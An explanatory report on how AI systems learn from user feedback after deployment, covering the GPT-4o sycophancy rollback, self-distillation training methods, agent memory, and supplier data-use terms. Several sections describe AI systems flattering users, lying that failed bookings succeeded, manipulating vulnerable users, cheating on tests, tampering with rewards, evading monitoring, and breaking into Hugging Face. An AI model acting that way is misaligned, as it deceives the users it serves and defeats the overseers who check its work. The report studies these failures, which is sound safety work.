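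On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much each change contributed.

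A small example shows how a useful additional reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The order switches when the ratings' share passes one third, even though the ratings themselves stay the same.

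OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. Results on the standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

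*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before a model learns from preferences. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since ratings can amplify an existing tendency. People also seem to reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, and people who received such answers trusted the models more.

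### Models that learn to manipulate users

Stronger optimisation for user ratings can produce behaviour worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a flight or other booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

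In another setting, users asked a chatbot for advice about harmful habits. Most rated the answers sensibly, but a minority, as small as 2%, gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habits. The model learned to recognise these users from character traits in the background information it received about them, and it encouraged their habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lowered its average rating, but the majority's ratings didn't stop it from raising that average by encouraging only the users who responded well.

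Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce manipulation in the advice setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model was worse at detecting. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models.

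Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and used language models to play all the users, so their experiments don't show how often models would game feedback in a real product. They do show that this can happen without a hostile trainer or many gullible users.

### Cheating in software tasks

Software agents can exploit both users and tests, and the tests are often flawed. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

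METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate therefore depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

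Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.) A trainer also has to choose how to count cheating attempts, and the choice has greater consequences in training, because counting an undetected cheat as a success encourages the model to repeat it.

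Models that learn to hack their rewards may also misbehave in other situations. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported that models that had learned to do so in its coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the instructions described possible hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most training settings.

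The spread from hacking to other misbehaviour was inconsistent. Models that had learned about the hacks from invented documents gave bad responses 15% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, in a test about framing a colleague. The largest model misbehaved only slightly more after learning to hack from the instructions. The documents alone made two of the four models behave worse before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't account for all of the effect.

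A later Anthropic experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), trained a much larger model in 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulations, the trained model attacked computer systems without permission, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring to get a higher score. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved when no grader was in view and misbehaviour wouldn't have earned a reward, so an ordinary check before release could easily miss the problem.

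In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent incidents of this kind, but their evidence comes from simulations and a model they deliberately exposed to hackable tasks.

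### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from live use has built-in protection against gaming, because real users need their work done and won't accept a trick, whereas a model that cheats on a benchmark just gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore works as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want.

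The claim is most convincing when users can see the result and judge it at once. A programmer notices if Composer makes no edit or the program won't start. Yet even in Cursor's two cases, users' annoyance didn't correct the model automatically, because the software had thrown away the failed episodes in one case and the reward formula didn't penalize unnecessary questions in the other. Live users made the faults easier to find, but someone still had to look for them, and engineers had to change how the training program used the evidence.

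The protection disappears when users can't see the result. The simulated travellers gave good ratings for bookings that didn't exist, and the customers in Kongsilp's experiment thanked an agent for changes it had never made to the database. A benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one would be much harder to game than the customers' feedback.

GPT-4o's users, however, could read every word of the answers, and many still liked them. They couldn't see what acting on bad advice would lead to weeks later. Likewise, the accountant can catch a wrong total on today's invoice but not a shortcut in the code that will cause trouble at the next rate change.

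### Users who give false feedback on purpose

Some users may try to train the system for their own benefit. A customer of the invoicing firm could report correct tax charges as errors until the agent learns to charge too little. Few honest users leave ratings, so it doesn't take many dishonest users to affect training. If 20 customers each leave one honest rating in a month and ten people each leave a false one, a third of the ratings are false. Random mistakes in rewards mostly weaken training, but these ten false ratings all push it in the same direction.

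Williams and colleagues list such poisoning as one reason feedback can be unreliable, but didn't test it. They also think users could train a model, on purpose or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile. Even then, the firm's average ratings might hardly change.

The firm can limit how much any one customer influences an update, which helps against a single dishonest customer but not against somebody with many accounts. A stronger protection is to treat a complaint about tax as a reason to check the original sale and train only on the result. This takes more work per signal and doesn't work for matters of taste, where no record can show who is right.

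### Held-out measures, regression tests and audits

A held-out measure is one that the trainer monitors but never includes in the reward. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge this way, and a trainer monitoring its scores could have stopped near step 240. Such a judge is too expensive to run on every attempt, but it can be used for occasional checks. A held-out measure can still become less reliable with repeated use. If the firm tries 50 versions of its agent and always keeps the one with the best held-out score, it is optimising that score too, only more slowly.

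Regression tests, like those Cursor runs before each release of Composer, are good at stopping known faults from returning but can't cover faults nobody has thought of. OpenAI ran into this problem with sycophancy, for which it had no release test. Simple counts of the agent's actions can help, since a sudden change in how often it edits, asks questions or makes invalid calls may reveal an exploit that nobody has identified yet.

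Human auditors can check work that users don't see. If the agent applies the wrong tax to 1% of refunds, an auditor who checks 300 refunds at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Manipulation aimed at a small group is easier to overlook. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with the vulnerable 2% of users, so auditors need to sample extra conversations with people who seem unlikely to notice or report a problem.

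Using an audit's findings directly as a reward is risky, because training can then teach the model to get past the auditor. Roughly this happened when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data and the lies about bookings gave way to subtler steering. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning a model writes before it acts, because such training could similarly teach the model to hide its intentions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it.

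## How feedback becomes a lasting change in behaviour

In the review comment on the tax change, the colleague wrote that refunds for goods sold before the change must keep the old rate. Even if the comment is honest and correct, how much the agent learns from it depends on what the firm does with it. If the firm saves the comment as a note, the agent can look up the rule before it next writes refund code. The firm can also train the model until it writes the code correctly without the note.

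### The correction as a note

Tablan and colleagues measured how much it helps an agent to keep written rules from its work with simulated bank customers. They used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a customer played by another model and changes records in a database. The agent has to search about 700 documents for the bank's rules. It solves a task only if the database ends up in the right state. The benchmark's software checked this and supplied the feedback after each attempt.

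The agent went through all 97 tasks four times with its weights frozen. In the basic arrangement, it could search the documents but remembered nothing between attempts. In another, it wrote a note after each attempt, knowing only whether it had succeeded. In the most informative arrangement, it also received a correction after each failure, which gave the verified sequence of actions and listed where its own had differed. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

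| What the agent kept | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Notes based on verdicts | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Notes based on corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |

For Mistral Large, notes from verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the rate without notes, and notes from corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The agent solved five to nine tasks on the first pass in all three arrangements, but on the fourth pass it solved 14 with notes from verdicts and 23 with notes from corrections. Without notes, it never solved 84 of the tasks. Corrections led to at least one success on 22 of these and verdicts on five, because a verdict can help the agent keep a solution it has found but can't supply one. Even with corrections, 83% of Mistral Large's attempts failed.

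After solving a task, Mistral solved it again on the next pass 65% of the time with notes from corrections, compared with 88% with notes from verdicts. One likely reason is that the agent can more easily repeat a solution it found itself than one it was given.

The notes might simply have stored the answers to repeated tasks. Tablan and colleagues argue that they did more, because each note describes a situation the agent has to recognise in a new conversation. They also gave each model the other's notes, and both improved, with Mistral succeeding in 28.9% of its attempts and Sonnet in 31.4%. But both models were still working on the tasks that the notes came from. When the agent reached the later tasks on its first pass, it already had notes on most of the earlier ones, yet it did no better than without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule. The results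 therefore support using notes for recurring work, such as refunds, but provide little evidence about new kinds of work.

The conditions were also favourable. The feedback was never wrong, and each correction was much more complete than the reviewer's one sentence, more like giving the agent the finished refund code with every difference from its own marked. Each arrangement ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues' company sells the memory system they tested.

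### The correction as a change to the weights

A note has no effect if the agent doesn't search for it. In January 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, proposed a way to train on written feedback directly, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Like Kleine Buening and colleagues' training on users' replies, it relies on a model's ability to recognise its mistake after reading feedback. The model with the feedback in view acts as a teacher for the same model without it. Applied to the refund comment, the method has four steps:

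1. The model receives the request x and writes an attempt y, in which refunds use today's tax rate.
2. The feedback f arrives. In the original experiments this was usually an error message, and here it is the reviewer's comment.
3. The training program adds f to the request and runs the same model over the attempt it has already written. The model writes nothing new. It only calculates how likely each possible token would have been if it had known f.
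4. The program adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without f move towards its probabilities with f.

The quantity that training reduces is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) ).

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are the same. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed at each update, because otherwise the model could reduce L by learning to ignore the feedback.

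Suppose that when the model chooses the date that sets the tax rate on a refund, only two continuations are possible:

| Next token | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | Log of the ratio (with ÷ without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 80% | 10% | −2.08 |
| Date of the sale | 20% | 90% | +1.50 |

This position adds about 1.36 to L (0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50). A line that opens the right file adds nothing if the comment doesn't change the probabilities of its tokens. GRPO, by contrast, would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative value. SDPO compares the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it also makes the date of the sale more likely even though the model never wrote it.

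Hübotter and colleagues compared the two methods on 131 programming competition problems, using half of each problem's tests during training and all of them for the final score. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. To find out whether the gain came from the feedback or the finer credit assignment, the researchers averaged SDPO's values into a single number per attempt. This version scored between GRPO and full SDPO, so both contributed.

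However, the feedback often included more than an error message. If another of the model's attempts at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher also received that solution. In a separate comparison, training reached 39.9% with only the error output, 42.6% with only successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. Error output alone therefore had no clear advantage over GRPO, although GRPO's 41.2% came from a longer run. A firm that learns from live work usually has only one attempt at each request, so it has no other, successful attempt to show the teacher. The reviewer's comment may partly make up for this, since it specifies what the code should do, which most error messages don't.

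With SDPO, a model can also learn before it has had any success, when a yes-or-no reward would teach it nothing. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine problems that the model, before training, had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They trained it separately on each problem, using feedback from its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a conversation that kept recent feedback in the context. On one problem, only SDPO succeeded, after 321 attempts. The firm could run that many attempts on a copy of its software, but not on real refunds.

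The teacher's quality depends on how well the model can use feedback. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion weights. Training eventually broke down when the teacher's weights changed as fast as the student's, but it was stable when the teacher changed slowly or not at all. Hübotter and colleagues caution that a model may learn nothing useful from misleading feedback. They didn't test agents that work over many steps, which the invoicing firm would need.

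### Training on the second attempt

A trainer can let the model write a better attempt and train on that, instead of re-scoring the original. Song, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (February 2026). The model answers a request, receives a written critique and answers again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce good second answers when given only the original request.

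The value of each revision is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of the agent's four first attempts at the refund code passes, and all four revisions pass after the reviewer's comment. The first attempts average 0.25, so each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO would give each revision zero, because it would compare the revisions only with one another.

Song and colleagues also tested training the model to predict the critique itself. Given its faulty refund code, the agent would learn to write the comment that old sales must keep the old rate. This may also improve the code it writes, because the same weights produce both the code and the criticism.

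Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics problems and on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, in which some characters always lie. The table shows scores on first attempts without any critique.

| Training method | Logic puzzles | Mathematics (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| GRPO on single attempts | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| GRPO with a critique between two attempts | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Learning from second attempts | 80.2% | 54.8% |
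| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% |

Placing a critique in the context during ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to revise its answers, but hardly improved its first attempts. What the model learned from the critique lasted only when the training objective applied it to the original request. Learning from second attempts also worked less well when the model was told only whether its answer was right or wrong, instead of being given a critique.

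The gains were much smaller in mathematics than on the puzzles. The critiques came from a model with 235 billion weights, while the learner had eight billion, so some of the improvement may reflect the larger model's knowledge. The firm's reviewer also knows things that the agent doesn't, but she can't write thousands of critiques.

### Early choices with late effects

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (June 2026), Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad objected that token-by-token teaching can overlook an early choice whose effects appear later. SDPO compares the student and the teacher at each position, but it doesn't account for the earlier token that led the student into a situation where the two disagree.

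In one example, a student chooses A, B or C twice and earns a reward of 1 if its first choice is B. At first, the student and teacher both choose each letter with probability 1/3. They differ only in what they do after choosing A, and the student isn't flexible enough to copy the teacher fully there. For the first choice, the student can change only the probability of A, while B and C share the rest equally.

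There is no disagreement at the first step, so token-by-token teaching does not change the probabilities of the first choice, and the expected reward stays at 1/3. If training also penalises choosing A for the later disagreement, the probability of A falls to 1/5, while the probability of B and the expected reward both rise to 2/5.

The example proves that leaving out later disagreement can matter, but not that including it always helps. The teacher also chooses B only a third of the time, so the corrected student does better than its teacher. This happens because B earns the reward and does not lead to the disagreement. If A had earned the reward instead, the same correction would have lowered the expected reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

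In the invoicing software, the early choice might be to store one tax rate per customer. The reviewer's comment could change the teacher's predictions only much later, when the refund code needs the old rate and can't find it. SDPO would then correct the refund code but not the storage decision. But the teacher has the comment in its context from the first token, so a capable model's predictions might also change at the storage decision.

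The proposed remedy, DistIL, is a variant of DAgger, the method that collects an expert's advice in situations the learner reaches. It replaces SDPO's measure of disagreement with the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p log q,

where p is the teacher's probabilities and q the student's. It also adds a term to the update that makes a token less likely if large disagreement follows it. The trainer can estimate the cross-entropy from examples of what the teacher would do, without knowing its probabilities, so the teacher could be a human expert.

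Agrawal and colleagues changed the measure because SDPO's measure can push a student in the wrong direction even when its teacher is better. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them with probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, and the teacher with probabilities of 30%, 5% and 65%. The teacher's average reward is 0.325, and the student's is 0.275. Yet a small idealised update with SDPO's measure lowers the student's average, because the answer worth 0.5 loses probability much faster than the best answer gains it. With cross-entropy, each probability moves towards the teacher's in proportion to the gap between them, and the average rises. The proof that this always works assumes that an update doesn't change which situations the student meets, which isn't true of an agent.

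DistIL brought a small improvement on programming problems, solving 48.2% compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO. Removing the term for later disagreement lowered DistIL's score on one set of science questions, which suggests that the term contributed to the gain there. None of these tests involved an agent whose early actions changed a firm's software.

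Dwarkesh Patel points out that once the student has made a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher wouldn't have taken, so the teacher's advice on that part is of little use. He suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards. For the refund code, this would give the student a complete correct version to learn from, but it would require generating more text.

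### What the model loses when it learns

Any change to the weights can also damage abilities unrelated to the lesson. Hübotter and colleagues checked for this by taking the model they had trained on programming problems and testing it on four other kinds of task. They compared SDPO with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning on successful answers that the model wrote after seeing feedback.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning | GRPO | SDPO |
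|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (trained) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Difficult user requests | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Broad knowledge | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 |

SDPO learned the most and, on average, lost the least. This is probably partly because it trains on the model's own attempts and changes little where the feedback makes no difference. Patel likewise argues that learning on the job should alter only what the task requires, and that fine-tuning a model on the full record of a session would make it memorise the transcript.

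Hübotter and colleagues conclude that SDPO avoids catastrophic forgetting. No ability collapsed, but the creative writing score fell by about a fifth after one round of training on one kind of task. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) states that self-distillation methods "have claimed" near-seamless continual learning. An agent that learns on the job would need many successive updates, and small losses could add up. Kongsilp's customer-service model, which trained every night, got much worse at telephone support while it practised mostly airline tasks.

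Notes don't change the model's weights, so they can't cause this kind of damage. They are also easier to manage. If the law on refunds changes again, the firm can edit one note. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), knowledge in the weights is hard to inspect, hard to delete and expensive to update, which is why most deployed agents keep their memory outside the model.

But *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) warns that automatic notes in an outside memory can make a prompt injection permanent. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent will read, such as a supplier's invoice. Its effect normally ends with the session, but an agent that copies the instruction into its notes may follow it for months.

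### Whether notes can carry a skill

Patel doesn't believe that a model can build up new skills by leaving itself written notes, any more than a beginner could learn the saxophone from notes written by earlier beginners. *Contextual Agentic Memory* makes a similar point more formally. If the only lasting change is to an agent's notes, the agent may perform better when it retrieves them, but without them it is exactly as capable as before.

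The banking results don't contradict this, because the agent mostly lacked knowledge. It could already talk to customers and use the bank's tools, and a note supplied the action that a particular situation required. The refund rule is the same kind of lesson. Once the agent knows that the sale date determines the rate, it can apply the rule without practice.

Text can also accumulate improvements that go beyond single facts. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method that improves text without changing any weights. An evaluator comments on the best versions so far, and a language model uses all the comments to write a new version. The loop can keep improving a text for up to 1,000 rounds.

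In one application, the text was a written formula for a drug molecule. The evaluator returned a prediction of how strongly the molecule would bind to its target, along with properties that could explain the result, such as a missing chemical group. On average, Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer runs of the binding simulator than REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method designed for molecules. Stanford AI Lab also reports that Feedback Descent did better than GRPO at improving a model's instructions.

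When Song and colleagues tried Feedback Descent on their logic puzzles, the model scored 5.5%, no better than the 5.8% it scored without any training. Training the weights on critiques instead raised its score above 80%. This is the most direct evidence here for Patel's view, since solving the puzzles requires reliable reasoning over many steps. However, the researchers were testing a rival to their own methods, and a stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B might make better use of written advice.

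Patel also argues that an agent can't keep everything it learns in its context. By his calculation, Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, but its weights hold only 0.075 bits for each token it saw in training, about 35 million times less. He thinks compressing the training data this much helps a model generalise. His calculation is a stronger argument against ever longer contexts than against notes, which take up space in the context only when the agent retrieves them.

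Patel acknowledges that one session usually provides too little data to improve the weights with current methods. The firm can use a note immediately, but training may have to wait for more examples. *ENGRAM* (2026) proposes combining the two by moving an agent's experience into the weights after verifying it. The firm could first save the reviewer's comment as a note, then train on it once enough correct refunds had confirmed the rule.

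## Sharing lessons between deployments and the right to use the data

A note in the invoicing firm's memory helps only that firm. But the model's supplier may have a thousand customers using copies for similar work and could combine the learning signals from all of them, whereas a human worker learns mostly from her own cases.

Pooling data across deployments helps most when each signal is weak. Suppose a change improves the agent's work by 0.1 standard deviations, a tenth of the usual spread in quality between episodes. Detecting it takes 16 / 0.1² = 1,600 episodes in each arm, or 3,200 in total, by the sample-size rule for A/B tests. A firm whose agent completes 10 episodes a day would need 320 days to collect them. A thousand such firms pooling their data would need less than eight hours.

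According to Dwarkesh Patel, every product that has successfully learned from live use has pooled the same kind of lesson across a huge number of users, as Cursor Tab does with its hundreds of millions of daily requests. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees raised Copilot's acceptance rates in several languages, but gives no figures.

### Common knowledge and one firm's knowledge

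The eight-hour figure assumes that the change helps every firm equally. More realistically, the gain at firm i is

δᵢ = δ + uᵢ,

where δ is the average gain across all firms and uᵢ is the part peculiar to firm i. Pooling gives an ever more precise estimate of δ, but the uᵢ cancel out in the average. If δ is 0.1 and the uᵢ follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the change makes the agent's work worse at about 31% of firms. A firm that wants to know whether it is one of them still has to measure the effect on its own episodes.

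Some knowledge is entirely specific to one firm. At the invoicing firm, the accountant may approve refunds of up to €500 herself and sends larger ones to the finance director. The other 999 firms have different limits and approvers, so their 9,990 daily episodes contain no information about this firm's rule. Training a single model on everyone's reactions could even teach it a typical limit that is wrong for this firm.

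Patel gives similar examples, such as how the parts of an organisation fit together, how to work with its people and systems, and what tends to go wrong there. He argues that this knowledge can't go into a shared training run.

However, the firm doesn't need 3,200 episodes to teach its agent the €500 limit, because the accountant can state it in one sentence and the agent can save that as a note. Averaging over many episodes is necessary only when each signal is weak, so a firm's own habits are easiest to learn when somebody can put them into words. Pooled training could also help indirectly by teaching the agent to look for an approval rule before sending money and to ask if it finds none, which is useful at every firm.

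### Who may use the data

A supplier can pool only the data its terms allow it to use. AI companies generally train on data from personal accounts unless the user refuses, and on data from business accounts only if the customer agrees. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok train on consumer conversations by default. Meta gives users in the United States no way to refuse, while users in the UK and the EU can object through a form.

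The main published terms are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

| Company and products | Date of terms | Training on personal accounts | Training on business accounts | How a personal user refuses |
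|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, Codex | March 2026, since updated | On by default | Only if the organisation opts in | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone"; Codex has a separate setting for full environments |
| Anthropic: Claude, Claude Code | August 2025 | On unless the user turns it off | Only if the organisation opts in | Turn off "Help improve our AI models" |
| Google: Gemini | May 2026 | On by default | Only with permission, outside the customer's own domain | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
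| GitHub: Copilot | April 2026 | On by default | No | Opt out under "Privacy" in the settings |
| Cursor: code editor and agent | September 2026 | When Privacy Mode is off | Same rule | Turn on Privacy Mode |

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. It now does so unless they opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. It keeps users' data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they refuse.

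A user who has refused to let a company train on her chats can still contribute data by rating an answer. If she clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google may collect the last 24 hours of her Gemini chats with her feedback, including any files in them, and keep them for up to three years. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar rule, which lets the company keep the whole conversation for up to five years. An accountant who rates an answer about an invoice on her personal account may pass on her customer's details without meaning to. But under Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company can't train on transcripts that Claude Code users share after a survey about their session.

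Coding tools can collect most of the behavioural signals that a trainer would want. GitHub's list of Copilot data includes suggestions that users accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and how users move through a project. GitHub doesn't train on stored private code, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while a personal user is working, unless that user opts out. Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off, according to wording recorded in September 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

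Employees who use personal plans at work can undo the protection of a business contract. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* prohibits staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

Business software doesn't always follow the general pattern. Atlassian, which makes the project-management tool Jira, began using customer data on 17 August 2026 to improve AI for all its customers, according to its *Data practices built for responsible AI*. It collects content such as task descriptions by default on its Free and Standard plans. It also collects metadata, meaning de-identified measures of how teams work. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* reports that only Enterprise customers can opt out of metadata collection.

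Google similarly treats customers' content differently from records of their behaviour. According to *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, the company doesn't train its general models on customers' documents without permission. But it may improve features such as autocomplete using anonymised or aggregated records of which spelling suggestions people accept.

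Withdrawing consent is difficult once a model has been trained on the data. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user opts out, the company excludes their stored chats from future training runs but does not remove them from runs already under way or models already trained. Atlassian has promised to retrain its models when a customer opts out, according to The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users*.

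Customers also have to trust that the software collects only what it should. In July 2026, a security researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding tool Grok Build had uploaded users' whole code repositories to the cloud, including files the AI wasn't supposed to open and secrets that users had deleted. Infobae's *SpaceXAI elimina los repositorios de los usuarios que Grok Build cargó* (2026) reports that the company disabled the uploads and that Elon Musk promised to delete the data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* covers a suspected leak during SpaceX's purchase of Cursor.

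These defaults exclude much of the most useful evidence, because long tasks with expert reviewers and measurable results mostly happen on business accounts. If only 20 of the thousand firms opted in, they would produce 3,200 episodes in 16 days. But if the gain varies between firms as in the example above, the average over 20 firms has a standard error of at least 0.2/√20, or about 0.045, however many episodes each firm provides. The gain of 0.1 is about 2.2 times this standard error, less than the 2.8 times that the sample-size rule requires. The firms that volunteer may also differ from the rest.

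### Learning without sharing the data

A firm that won't share its data can still let its agent learn. The simplest way is to give the agent a separate memory, which the firm can keep on its own computers. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of learning after release, and predicts that memories and revised instructions will spread first. A separate memory stops other firms from learning the €500 limit, but if the supplier runs the model, the agent still has to send the supplier relevant notes, such as that limit, with each request.

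A separate adapter stores the lessons in a small set of added weights. In a common design, the model's original weight matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model uses

W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A supplier can therefore run one shared model for all its customers and add each firm's adapter when that firm sends a request. Deleting the adapter removes everything the model learned from the firm. But the supplier usually needs the firm's data to train the adapter, and ten episodes a day may be too few to train it well.

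The firm can avoid sending its data anywhere by training on its own machines, provided that it has the model's weights and enough computing power. In federated learning, many firms train their own copies and send the supplier only the changes to the weights, Δᵢ. The supplier then updates the shared model by the average,

Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_F) / F,

where F is the number of firms. This restores much of the benefit of pooling without collecting any invoices, but the average again loses what is peculiar to each firm. An individual update can also reveal parts of the data behind it, so suppliers may need to add noise or use encryption that shows them only the total.

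A firm could combine these methods, taking tax rules and coding skills from the shared model while keeping its approval limits in a private memory. Gradient Flow expects continual weight updates to come later, because companies will want protection against forgetting, privacy leaks and poisoned data, and a way to undo a bad update. It expects these updates to appear first in high-volume work with clear feedback.

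### Testing a model that keeps changing

Learning in use also makes safety testing harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that evaluators currently test a frozen model. Their results stay valid until the next release if customers use that same model, but soon become outdated if the model learns from its users, because nobody is using the tested version any more.

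The Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that passed its safety tests. Over six months, it could learn about attack methods from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It could also learn to give in more often when users object to a refusal, because many of them have a good reason for their request and the model is trained to satisfy users. It might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. These changes could happen without an attacker, because learning alters the same weights that hold the model's safety training.

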